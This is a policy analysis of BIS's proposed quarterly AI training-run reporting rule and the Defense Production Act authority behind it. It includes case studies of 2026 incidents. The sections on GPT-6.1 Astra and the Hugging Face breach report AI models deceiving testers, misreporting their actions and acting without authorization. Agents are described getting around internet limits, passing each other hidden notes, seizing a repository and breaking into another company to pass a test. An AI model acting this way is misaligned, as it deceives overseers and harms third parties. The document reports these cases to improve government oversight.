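MIRI mainly worried that a company might start a risky run just after one report so that the next was as far away as possible. It recommended requiring a company that unexpectedly decides on a covered run to tell BIS promptly, for example within one business week. It also wanted companies to report departures from the plans they had described.

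Larkfield's run shows how much these choices matter. The table is based on the assumptions that BIS sends its questions a week after each notice, that the twice-yearly reports fall in April and October, and that the annual report falls in April.

| Schedule | When BIS hears of the run | When answers are due |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly, 30 days to answer | Day 44 | Day 81 |
| Quarterly, plus MIRI's one-week notice | 35 days before the start | Day 2 |
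| Twice a year, 60 days to answer | Day 136 | Day 203 |
| Once a year, 60 days to answer | Day 318 | Day 385 |

If companies reported once or twice a year and sent no other notices, BIS would learn of this 90-day run only after it had ended. Annual reports that still covered only the next six months of plans would also give BIS no advance notice of any run starting in the other half of the year, no matter how early the company had planned it. BIS could ask for twelve months of plans instead, but MIRI pointed out that developers already have trouble predicting six.

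MIRI also wanted BIS to keep the interval between reports in proportion to the typical length of a large training run, and to check how accurately companies predicted their own plans. Adjusting the interval is sensible, since a fixed one misses more as runs get shorter, but doing so strictly could be burdensome. If typical runs took 29 days and BIS matched the interval to them, companies would have to report about every month. Requiring a notice for each unplanned run addresses the same problem and requires no extra reporting from a company that keeps to its plans.

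Other commenters wanted companies to report discoveries as well as decisions. Chaudhry proposed a one-week deadline for reporting dual-use capabilities that companies could not reasonably have expected from their planned activities. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, asked for notice within five days of any major improvement with imminent implications for national defense. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends reports outside the quarterly schedule to catch rapid breakthroughs.

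The case for these reports is that quarterly answers can be slow even when everyone meets the deadlines. Suppose Larkfield sends its answers on 21 August and finds a dangerous capability the next day. If it has to notify BIS of another run in October, BIS will send new questions on 22 October and receive the answers by 21 November, 91 days after the discovery. If it has no other run to report, the regulation may not require it to report the discovery.

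A duty to report discoveries is harder to enforce than MIRI's duty to report unplanned runs. Computing records can show whether a run exceeded 10^26 operations and when it began. But it takes judgment to decide whether an improvement is "major" or its implications "imminent", and the company would be the first to decide. The company might also avoid the deadline by postponing the test that would reveal the capability. BIS could have reduced the first problem by listing the results that count, such as a model passing a named test of biological weapons skills, and by accepting a preliminary report within the week and a proper analysis later.

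BIS could also have improved on MIRI's proposal by requiring companies to give notice before starting any covered run they had not already reported. Otherwise, a company that decided on Monday to start on Wednesday could finish its first days of training before telling anyone. With that requirement and a short list of reportable discoveries, BIS could have accepted full reports twice a year, as CCIA and SIIA wanted, and still have learned of Larkfield's run before it began.

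## Asking questions that reach internal AI research

Because the quarterly notice could be so brief, BIS would have depended on its follow-up questions. It committed in the Federal Register to asking about four subjects: training activities and their protection, the ownership and security of model weights, red-team results, and other information on safety, reliability or national security risks.

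### What a useful answer would contain

A company would need to describe each training run separately, including when it starts and ends, how many operations it will use, how the company counted them, and whether the run starts from scratch or continues from an existing model. Without that last detail, BIS could mistake a refinement of an old model for a new one.

BIS also had to ask how companies protect "the integrity of that training process against sophisticated threats". Integrity here means that nobody changes the data, the code or the weights without permission. A company that claimed "industry-standard access controls" would have told BIS almost nothing. BIS would have learned more from asking how many people and automated accounts can change the training code, who reviews the changes, and how far hired hackers got in the last test of the defenses.

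The rule mentions both ownership and possession of weights because a developer may own weights that sit on a cloud company's machines. Developers also save copies, called checkpoints, during training. A useful answer would therefore list every copy, with its location, its holder and the number of accounts that can read it. Such a list can be hard to complete. In July 2026, after a security incident discussed below, OpenAI set out to shut down a family of research models. According to the company's technical report on the incident, staff reported by 23 July that all work with those models had stopped, but on 29 July OpenAI shut down one more checkpoint that it had since found in light use.

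Red-team results mean little without the test conditions, because the same model can score very differently depending on its tools, the time it has and whether its safeguards are on. OpenAI, for example, runs a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym without the filters it uses in its products, to measure the most that a model can do. BIS would need to know these conditions, what the company changed after a bad result, and how the model did when retested. Biden's order referred to federal testing guidance, but BIS dropped that reference and asked only for "relevant" testing, without saying who would decide what was relevant.

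In the preamble, the explanation published with the proposed regulation, BIS named four dangerous capabilities whose test results it wanted.

| Capability | What a useful result would show |
|---|---|
| Making it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons | How much further novices get with the model than with a web search |
| Finding software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them | How many real flaws the model found and turned into working attacks without help |
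| Using software or tools to influence real or virtual events | What the model did with the accounts and programs it could operate, including anything nobody had asked for |
| Self-replication or propagation | Whether the model could copy its weights to another machine and keep running there, and at which step it failed |

BIS wanted the results of tests that a company "has conducted", so a company that had never tested for self-replication would have had no results to send. The list also leaves out the evasion of human control through deception, a danger that BIS included in its definition of a dual-use foundation model. A company could have reported on all four capabilities without mentioning a test in which its model lied about what it had done. BIS could still have asked about such a test, because its definition of red-teaming covers "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors".

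The fourth subject has no standard answer, since its content depends on what BIS decides to ask.

### Models that stay inside the company

The reporting duty in the proposed regulation begins with training and does not depend on release, sale or customers. A company that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and used it only for its own research would still have had to notify BIS. This is the design's most useful feature for anyone concerned with internal AI development, meaning the training, testing and use of models inside a company. A duty that began at release would have missed models that companies never meant to release, including the one that did most of the damage in the July 2026 incident.

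The design is weaker once training ends, because using a finished model is not an applicable activity. BIS could still have asked about a finished model if the company had another run or a new cluster to report, since the third subject covers "any developed dual-use foundation model", not just the one in the notice. The largest developers seem to train models almost continuously, so BIS could probably have questioned them every quarter. But a company that trained one very capable model and then spent a year using it for research could have sent statements of no activity throughout that year.

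### What BIS did not expressly ask about

AI companies now use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyze the results. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) explains why outsiders might want to know how far this has gone. Automated research could bring dangerous capabilities sooner, perhaps before anyone has prepared defenses. It could also widen what the paper calls the "oversight gap", the difference between how much checking the research needs and how much it gets. Agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software) can produce more experiments and code than people have time to review, and a company may employ fewer researchers to review them. But automation could also narrow the gap, since AI tools can help with the checking and agents leave more detailed records of their work than people do.

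Outsiders can't settle this by testing released models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that public benchmarks cannot reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. Yet none of BIS's four subjects expressly mentions:

- how much of a company's own AI research its models carry out;
- how much computing power that work uses;
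- which of the company's systems its internal agents can read or change;
- what has gone wrong while the company was using a model internally.

BIS's reasons for the rule help explain the omission. BIS treated models as products for the defense industry to use, rather than as tools a company uses to develop its next model.

### How far the four subjects stretch

The fourth subject covers any other information about whether these models are safe and reliable, as well as activities or risks that raise national security concerns. Incidents fit this wording well. An agent's escape from a test environment is information about the model's safety, and if the agent then enters another organization's computers, national security officials have reason to be concerned. Information about what agents can access also fits, because the harm an unreliable model can do depends on what it can change.

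The wording is harder to apply to the automation of research. The share of a company's research that AI carries out is not direct evidence of whether any particular model is safe or reliable, so BIS would have had to argue that rapid automation is itself a risk to national security. Many people believe that it is, but if the phrase covers that, it is hard to think of anything an AI company does that it would exclude. A standard legal argument against such readings is that general words at the end of a list cover only things like those before them. The first three subjects concern particular models and how companies protect and test them, not how a company divides work between its staff and its software. BIS could not have relied on the President's words either, because the White House order lists only the first three subjects.

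The first subject offers BIS a better argument. It covers "any ongoing or planned activities related to training, developing, or producing" these models. Agents that write the training code for a company's next model are plainly helping to develop it, so BIS could ask how much of the work they do and how much computing power they use. It could also ask what they can change, because an agent with access to the training code could affect the integrity of training. A company might object that its own agent is not a "sophisticated threat", but that objection is less convincing than it was before the summer of 2026.

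The bigger, practical weakness is that a company would have had to answer only the questions BIS sent it, so BIS needed to know what to ask. In 2024, hardly anyone would have thought to ask whether AI agents being tested were leaving each other messages in a software repository.

### Applying the rule to 2026

The proposed rule was never in force, but applying its text to the events of 2026 shows what BIS would have learned. The next three cases do this, assuming that BIS had kept its 2024 thresholds and sent its questions one week after each notice date. Answers would then have been due on 22 May, 21 August and 21 November.

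### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In internal tests the model had shown more deceptive behavior than its predecessor and had sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. It had also carried on with tasks without asking permission and relied on outside tools when doing so was unsafe (Mint, *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told journalists that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (ITPro, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*).

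OpenAI would probably have owed BIS a notice, even though it decided not to release the model. The press accounts give no figure for the model's training compute, but the threshold of 10^26 operations was low by the standards of late 2026. However, the name suggests that OpenAI made GPT-6.1 by training GPT-6 further. If that training used less than 10^26 operations, OpenAI could have argued that it was a separate run, too small to report. Otherwise it would have had to mention the model in its July notice at the latest, assuming it had by then planned to train the model, which was due out in October.

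The answer to the question about red-team results would have revealed the facts, since acting without permission and misreporting are "undesirable system behaviors". But BIS would have needed to ask for all red-team results, because the four capabilities in its preamble do not include deception. If OpenAI ran the decisive tests after answering BIS in August, the results would have been due on 21 November, almost eight weeks after the press had the main findings.

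ITPro notes that OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 internally. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), a Russian summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting, OpenAI expects to put the model's base through more reinforcement learning and build further GPT-6 models from it. BIS counts reinforcement learning as training, so a large enough run would have required a new notice on 15 October. The first subject would then have given BIS a reason to ask whether OpenAI had found the cause of the deception before building on the same base. But the rule would not have required OpenAI to tell BIS who was using GPT-6.1 in the meantime, or what the model could access, unless BIS asked.

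### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The agents were looking for material that would help them pass the test. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model that it had not intended to release and only a few of its staff used. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sold to customers, played a smaller part.

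OpenAI describes the research model as "comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol". It does not give a number of operations, but a model of that size in 2026 very likely exceeded the threshold, counting all its training. On that assumption, OpenAI would have had to send BIS a notice in April, because the model was in training while the early warning signs were appearing, and another in July, because OpenAI did not stop all training related to it until 25 July. The table lists the events OpenAI reported alongside the dates on which BIS would have heard from the company.

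| Date in 2026 | What happened | Step under the proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April | | Notice due |
| 8–13 May | Agents in training try to get around limits on their internet access and start leaving each other notes | |
| 22 May | | Answers due |
| 26 May | By this date agents have reached the internet through a software flaw; at about this time an internal team notices | |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | |
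| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken administrator-level control of a software repository, and takes it offline | |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | |
| 15 July | | Notice due |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the breach | |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly | |
| 22 July | | BIS sends questions |
| 21 August | | Answers due |
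| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | |

The July notice would have fallen two days after the breach and five days before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. If OpenAI had answered honestly, it would have reported that a run was under way. BIS would have sent its questions the day after the public disclosure and received the answers five days before the technical report was published. BIS might have received more detail than the public did, but too late to prevent anything.

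Two of its questions would have been relevant. The hacking test was a structured search for dangerous capabilities, so its results belong under red-teaming, and the agents' actions are a good example of using "software or tools to influence real or virtual events". The takeover of the software repository happened during earlier runs of the same test, but the incidents of early May took place in training runs and therefore concern the protection of the training process. If OpenAI had described that protection in its May answers, it would have described the system as its engineers had designed it, with each agent in an isolated environment and a controlled route to the software packages it needed. OpenAI would have believed this description, but it would already have been out of date. Asking when a safeguard last failed is much more useful here than asking how it is supposed to work.

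The reporting deadline matters as much as the wording of the questions. If OpenAI had been required to report such failures within a week of noticing them, it would have had to tell BIS about the unauthorized internet access by about 2 June, 39 days before the breach began. Whether it would have done so depends on how BIS defined a failure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the significance of the agents' message board. People who don't recognize an incident as serious will not report it under a rule that covers only "serious" incidents. They are more likely to report it if the rule lists the specific event, such as a model reaching the internet when its developer meant to keep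 it offline.

BIS could also have chosen a longer period for its questionnaire than the outside review covered. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organizations, to study only the part of the incident between 7 and 13 July. That period leaves out everything that happened in May and June.

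### The share of research that Claude "leads"

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published measurements of how much its AI model, Claude, contributes to its research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads", the second-highest level on a scale devised by Epoch AI, means that AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no measured area of research in which Claude worked without human involvement.

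Anthropic produced this figure itself, with Claude's help. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how much of each kind of task AI was doing, and separate Claude models then assigned the levels. Claude models therefore both did the work and judged how much of it they had done. The rise is too steep to be entirely an artifact of the method, but 26% is only a rough figure.

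The proposed rule would not have required a notice of this change, because a company that hands more research to a model is not conducting a covered training run or acquiring a cluster. Anthropic would probably have had to notify BIS about other activities in both April and July, so BIS could have asked about automation each time. None of the four subjects would have prompted BIS to ask, although the first would have justified the question. If BIS had asked the right question, it might have learned by 22 May that the share had been tiny in February, and by 21 August that it was rising fast.

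BIS would have learned little sooner than it did from Anthropic's voluntary publication, which came less than four weeks after the August answers, but it could have gotten figures it could compare across companies. Anthropic chose what to measure and when to publish, and its rivals may measure differently or not at all. BIS could have given every company the same scale and sampling method, then asked for the records behind the results. It could also have used section 705 to make companies keep those records, so that no company could have avoided answering for long by saying it had never measured its automation.

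Anthropic's other figures help with deciding how many incidents to ask for. About 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August. Software checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 actions. Another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and people reviewed about 50 of them. If BIS had asked for every blocked action, it would have received more reports than it could handle. At that rate of human review, people would look at about 650 transcripts a quarter, and only the cases they judged to be real violations would need to go to BIS.

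Anthropic also published how it divided its computing power in one week of July. About 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety, or 12% counting only research driven by AI. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj notes Anthropic's caution that safety research can take a lot of time without needing much computing power. The percentages also do not show how much computing power the agents used in total, which BIS would need to know to judge how quickly automated research could grow.

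### Questions that would close the gaps

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting on the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI systems subvert their developers' controls, the distribution of computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to capital. They also suggest that companies keep lists of what their AI systems are allowed to do. Several of the following questions draw on these ideas.

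| Sample question | Subject that best supports it |
|---|---|
| Last quarter, what share of your AI research tasks did AI systems complete while a person only supervised? Explain how you chose and rated the tasks, and have people re-rate 200 of them. | Training activities |
| What share of your AI research spending went to computing power and other capital, and what share to staff? | Training activities |
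| How many chip-hours did you use for agents doing AI research, for training, for safety research and for serving customers? | Training activities |
| Which training code, data, weights, security settings and monitoring systems can internal agents change without a person's approval? | Protection of training and weights |
| Which models above the threshold have you trained but not released? Who uses each one, for what purpose, and with which safeguards turned off? | Training activities and red-team results |
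| When did a model enter a network, account or system without authorization, evade monitoring, or give a false account of its actions? When did someone notice, and what did you do? | Other information |

The questions work best together. A company has some freedom in deciding which tasks AI "completed", but less in reporting what it spent on chips and salaries, so the second answer is a check on the first. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about combining measures, with the example that errors in AI-written research become more worrying if the company also lets AI make more of its important decisions.

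A company would answer the first five questions each quarter. It would answer the last by sending a short report within a week of noticing an incident and a fuller account afterwards. The answer about agents' access would be valuable to a thief, so BIS could read it at the company's offices and keep no copy.

### Whether these are still industrial base questions

A company's lawyers would object that BIS had moved from studying an industry to supervising research. BIS says the purpose of its surveys is to measure an industry's performance and draw attention to "diminishing manufacturing capabilities", which looks very different from collecting a record of every lie a model told its users.

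The objection is weaker against the first three questions than one might expect. BIS could ask a shipyard how much of its welding is done by robots, how many hours the robots run, and what the yard spends on machines and on welders. Answers to the questions about automated research would give BIS the same information about AI developers, and would show how fast the industry could expand its output if the government needed it to. In this respect, the questions BIS left out fit an industrial base survey better than some it planned to ask, such as the one on self-replication.

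Agents' access is a security matter, and BIS was already required to ask about the security of training and weights. Unreleased models are part of what an industry can supply, though who uses them inside the company matters less to defense production. Questions about incidents are the hardest to justify. A break-in at another company concerns national security whoever commits it, but a false progress report from a coding agent usually doesn't, so BIS would be wise to limit the question to unauthorized access and evasion of monitoring. The one-week deadline makes the question harder to justify, because people studying an industry rarely need information that quickly.

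*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report by Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) for the Institute for Progress, a policy think tank, recommends that companies publish information on trends in automated research and that Congress legislate on incident reporting. This division is probably right, and California law already requires reporting on internal use. BIS could reasonably use the Defense Production Act to ask about automation, computing power and access, but its authority to require prompt incident reports would be much more secure under a law that mentioned them.

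## Keeping the duty in force

On the day he took office, President Trump ended the AI reporting program by revoking Executive Order 14110 along with 77 other presidential orders and memoranda. BIS had not finished its quarterly reporting rule, so he had no regulation to repeal. Even a finished rule would have depended on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lapsed for six weeks in 2025 and will lapse again after 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it.

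### The opposition

Trump told a rally in Iowa in December 2023 that he would cancel Biden's AI order if he won. House Republicans held a hearing in March 2024 titled "White House Overreach on AI". Republicans repeated Trump's promise in their July 2024 party platform, writing that the order "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology".

The complaint about left-wing ideas had little to do with the reporting duty. Section 4.2 covered training runs, security and dangerous capabilities, while other parts of Biden's order dealt with discrimination, workers' rights, immigration and consumer protection. But Trump revoked the whole order, including section 4.2. Biden could have reduced this risk by putting the reporting duty in a short, separate order focused on defense. Trump kept at least one of Biden's other technology orders, a four-day-old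 order on cybersecurity, which he amended that June. He might still have revoked a separate reporting order, but he would have needed a reason to revoke it in particular.

The complaint about innovation was more relevant. Critics feared that new duties would slow American developers while their Chinese rivals carried on. The objections in industry's comments to BIS mostly concerned the details of the reports. Defenders of the rule replied that it would cost developers little and would not require anyone to ask for permission. Their answer was weaker for those who saw reporting as a first step toward licensing, since BIS itself had talked of models meeting "stringent standards".

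J. D. Vance, then a senator and soon to be Trump's running mate, suggested at a Senate hearing in July 2024 that the big AI companies wanted regulation because it would protect them from competitors. The reporting rule was a poor example, because its threshold was so high that at first only the biggest companies would have had to report. His point would have become stronger if BIS had left the threshold unchanged as training runs grew and smaller companies had begun to cross it.

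Others thought the Defense Production Act was the wrong law to use, an objection that does not depend on which party is in power. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the Act as a general-purpose tool that presidents of both parties use to intervene in the economy.

### What Trump revoked and what he left in place

Trump revoked Biden's order with Executive Order 14148. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, he told his advisers and agency heads to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. They had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of strengthening America's dominance in AI. If an agency could not do this immediately, it had to grant all available exemptions in the meantime.

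The review could not have had much effect on the reporting program, because the January 2024 survey was over and the quarterly rule was still a draft. The reports might also have passed Trump's test. He said that American dominance was meant to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security, and BIS had justified the reports on the last two grounds.

The revocation removed Commerce's instruction to collect AI reports but did not formally withdraw the proposed rule. An agency normally withdraws a proposal by publishing a notice in the Federal Register, though it can also leave one unfinished for years. Readers can check the proposal's formal status by searching for its identification number, RIN 0694-AJ55, in the Federal Register and in the Unified Agenda, the government's twice-yearly list of planned rules.

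Formally withdrawing the proposal would make little practical difference. BIS wrote it to carry out an order that is no longer in force, and chose thresholds that suited the models of 2024. If a later president wanted quarterly reports, BIS would do better to write a new proposal and take new comments than to finish the old one.

Trump also left section 705 and BIS's survey regulations in place. Only Congress can repeal section 705, and BIS still uses its power to survey industry. In November 2026, BIS announced a survey with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. They planned to ask roughly 500 manufacturing organizations what was holding back 3-D printing in the defense industry, according to Newsroom America, a news site. BIS could still survey AI developers in the same way.

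### The answers BIS had already collected

Neither of Trump's orders mentions the answers to the January 2024 survey. Federal agencies may not destroy records without authority from the National Archives, so BIS should still have the answers unless an approved schedule let it discard them. Section 705(d), not Biden's order, makes the answers confidential, so BIS must still keep them secret and could probably still use them in a defense study.

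The companies' answers are much less useful than they were, because they describe plans and security as of early 2024, a year before the first publicly known model crossed the reporting threshold. They might now be most useful for finding out how well developers predict their own training runs. BIS could compare the January 2024 plans with what the companies went on to train, a check MIRI had asked for.

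### Would a final rule have survived?

BIS had 101 days between the end of the comment period and Trump's inauguration, which was probably enough time to finish the rule. In its last week under Biden, BIS published a much more complicated rule on exports of AI chips, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it, BIS announced that it would rescind the framework and told its officials not to enforce it.

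If BIS had instead published the quarterly reporting rule in early December 2024, companies would have sent one round of notices by the 15 January deadline, five days before Trump took office. Revoking Biden's order would not have cancelled the rule, but Trump's officials would have decided what questions to send, if any, and could have ended the program in several ways.

| Way of ending the rule | What it takes | Could BIS bring the rule back? |
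|---|---|---|
| Non-enforcement | A decision not to send questions or pursue missing notices | Yes, at any time |
| Repeal by BIS | A published proposal, at least 30 days for comments, written responses and a reasoned explanation | Yes, through another rulemaking |
| Congressional Review Act | A majority in both houses and the President's signature | Not in substantially the same form, unless Congress passes a new law |

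The easiest way to end the useful part of the program would have been not to enforce it. BIS had no deadline for sending its questions, so it could have chosen not to send them. Courts rarely interfere with such decisions. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should normally presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce. The Office of Management and Budget could also have let its approval of the questions expire, since these approvals last three years at most. Companies could then have ignored the questions without penalty.

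To repeal the rule properly, BIS would have had to follow section 709 of the Defense Production Act (50 U.S.C. 4559), which exempts regulations under the Act from the usual rulemaking procedure but imposes a similar one. BIS must publish a proposal, allow at least 30 days for comments, consider all of them and respond in writing. It can skip the proposal in "urgent and compelling circumstances", but only for a temporary rule. In 2024, BIS gave the public a month to comment, about the minimum, and it could have moved just as quickly on a repeal.

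A court could still have reviewed the repeal. The exemption covers sections 551 to 559 of title 5, while judges' power to set aside arbitrary decisions comes from sections 701 to 706. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court overturned the Reagan administration's repeal of a car safety requirement because the agency had not explained it adequately. But BIS could easily have explained its repeal, perhaps by accepting the trade associations' view of the burden. It is also hard to see who could have sued. The companies would have welcomed the repeal, and an advocacy group would have had to show that it was injured by the loss of confidential reports it could never have read.

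The Congressional Review Act would have been the most damaging route for overturning the reporting rule. It lets Congress overturn a recent rule by a resolution that senators cannot filibuster. If an agency finishes a rule late in a session, the next session gets a new chance to overturn it. In 2025, this applied to rules from as far back as August 2024, and the new Congress used the law against more than a dozen of the Biden administration's rules. Section 709 would probably not have protected the reporting rule, because the Congressional Review Act is in another chapter of title 5.

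After Congress overturns a rule this way, the agency may not issue another that is "substantially the same" unless a later law authorizes it. If BIS had rushed out the quarterly rule in December 2024 and Congress had overturned it, a future president who wanted the reports would have needed a new statute. As things stand, that president could direct BIS to propose the rule again. So BIS's failure to finish the rule may have left the program in a better legal position than finishing it late.

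BIS could have avoided this danger only by issuing the final rule before August 2024. It sent out the survey in January but took another seven and a half months to publish its proposal. If it had published the proposal in April, a 30-day comment period would have left it about two months to finish the rule by the end of July.

Even then, Trump's officials could have repealed the rule or ignored it. They might have kept it, since the information was useful for national security and the leading developers had not objected to reporting itself. But given the party's promise and the fate of the chip rule, it would probably have survived the inauguration but not lasted through 2025. The main benefit would have been one or more rounds of reports, giving later governments some evidence about whether they were worth having.

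### The sunset clause

A president who supported the reporting duty would still have depended on Congress to renew section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which is temporary. Congress has never made most of the Act permanent. The Congressional Research Service lists only four sections that do not expire, including those on voluntary agreements with industry and on foreign acquisitions of American companies.

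Congress has extended the Act's temporary provisions at least 53 times since 1950, or about once every 17 months. The 2014 and 2019 renewals lasted five and six years, but the recent ones have been much shorter. The table compares them with the quarterly dates in BIS's proposed rule, as if the rule had been in force.

| Period | Section 705 | Notices that would have been due |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 September 2025 | In force | All |
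| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed | None; the 15 October date falls in the gap |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force | 15 January |
| Up to 30 September 2026 | In force after another extension | 15 April and 15 July |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force after another extension | 15 October |

The gap in 2025 coincided with a government shutdown, and the law that ended the shutdown also renewed the Act. For the latest extension, the Senate Appropriations Committee's August draft, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), changed the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. Trump signed the funding bill on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). This extension added 72 days, which is shorter than one of BIS's quarterly reporting periods.

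Government funding runs out on the same date. At the end of November Congress had not agreed on a plan, and CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported that the White House had suggested a stopgap lasting until 31 March 2027. By 2 December negotiators were working toward a three-month package into late March, but were still arguing about limits on military action against Iran (Bloomberg, *US government shutdown talks intensify as Democrats seek limits on Iran military*). Congress attached the Act's November 2025 and September 2026 extensions to funding bills, so it will probably try to do so again. The Act's immediate future therefore depends partly on a dispute unrelated to defense production or AI.

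Congress could also use the annual defense authorization bill, as it did for the last long renewal. Congress has passed one every year for 65 years, as Holland & Knight notes in Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). The House passed this year's bill in July, but the Senate had not voted on its own version by late October.

### What a lapse does to a reporting duty

When section 705 lapses, a reporting rule based on it stays in the Code of Federal Regulations, but BIS has no power to enforce it. A company that missed a notice date during the lapse would commit no offense, and Congress could not make the missed notice a crime afterwards, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. The government can still prosecute violations committed before the lapse, because a general federal law (1 U.S.C. 109) preserves liability for breaking a temporary statute before it expired, unless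 that statute provides otherwise.

Once Congress renewed section 705, the duty would resume without a new rulemaking, but some information could be permanently lost. Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer from the earlier examples, decided on 20 July 2025 to start a 90-day training run on 1 August. It would have had nothing to report on 15 July, and on 15 October the run would have been under way but the law would have lapsed. By the next notice date, 15 January 2026, the run would have been over for 11 weeks. Because BIS's wording covered only current and planned activities, Larkfield could have argued that it never had to report the run.

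BIS could solve this with a sentence requiring companies to send a notice within, say, two weeks of any renewal, covering everything since their last one. This would not punish anyone for staying silent during the lapse, because BIS would ask about past events only after regaining the power to ask, much as it does in an ordinary industry survey.

Companies could keep reporting voluntarily during a lapse, but some might have good reasons not to. The duty to answer would no longer override their confidentiality agreements. Section 707 of the Act, which does not expire, protects companies from damages for complying with a rule. It would still cover answers given before the lapse, but a company that answered during the lapse would find it harder to claim that it was complying with a rule.

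A lapse would also weaken confidentiality, because the ban on disclosing companies' answers expires along with the duty to provide them. The Trade Secrets Act would still make it a crime for officials to reveal confidential business information, and BIS could still withhold the answers from most requests under the Freedom of Information Act. But a company asked to describe how it guards its model weights might reasonably want stronger protection. BIS could promise in its rule to treat all answers as confidential during any lapse, although breaking that promise would not carry the criminal penalty in section 705(d).

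A six-week lapse is manageable, especially if a shutdown has already left BIS short of staff, but a longer one would be serious. The Act also lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War and would have covered at least three quarterly notice dates. Congress did not hurry to renew the Act even during a war, so it probably wouldn't hurry to preserve an AI reporting program.

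Every renewal also gives opponents a chance to change the law. In 2023–24, members of Congress introduced bills to prohibit using the Act for electric vehicles and for solar panels. A similar ban on using it for AI reporting would need only one sentence in a must-pass bill.

### The DPA Modernization Act of 2026

The DPA Modernization Act (H.R. 7688) would extend the Defense Production Act to 30 September 2031. Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced the bill in February 2026 with two other Republicans and two Democrats. The House Financial Services Committee supported it by 41 votes to none and reported an amended version on 15 April.

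The bill does not mention quarterly AI reports, but it would change several parts of the law on which they would depend. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these provisions:

| Provision | Likely effect on AI reporting |
|---|---|
| Extend the expiring powers to 30 September 2031 | Nearly five years without a lapse |
| Raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information from $10,000 to $100,000 | Small for companies, which can probably already be fined up to $200,000 under the general criminal code |
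| Raise the maximum fine for unlawful disclosure by the same amount | A somewhat stronger deterrent to leaks |
| Forbid the President to obtain sensitive personal information through section 705 | Limits on questions about named employees and users |
| Add public health emergency preparedness and response to the definition of national defense | A stronger basis for asking about biological weapons tests |
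| Create a Subcommittee on Emerging Technology | A group in government with a reason to request a study of AI |

The ban on personal information covers any personal data whose loss or disclosure could cause someone substantial harm, embarrassment, inconvenience or unfairness. BIS could still ask how many employees can copy a model's weights, but asking for their names and the results of their background checks might be unlawful. Developers would also have to remove users' personal details from any chat records they attached to an incident report. This would take some work, but BIS rarely needs to know who the users were.

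The change to the definition of national defense would strengthen one of the weakest parts of BIS's 2024 argument, the link between an industry study and biological weapons tests. If preparing for public health emergencies counted as national defense in its own right, BIS could connect these tests directly to national defense. The change would not strengthen the link to tests of self-replication.

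The new subcommittee would belong to the Defense Production Act Committee, a group of agency heads that currently reports to Congress mainly on priority orders. It would choose which technologies to cover, though it would have to consider AI, and analyze how those technologies might affect activities essential to the national defense. The provision gives the subcommittee no power of its own to question companies, but it could ask BIS for a survey, as other parts of government do.

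The bill as Davidson introduced it would also have weakened section 705. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) deletes the words "or appropriate, in his discretion", so the President could demand only necessary information. It also replaces "in order" with "essential" in the power to obtain information for industry studies, which would limit that power to information essential to performing them.

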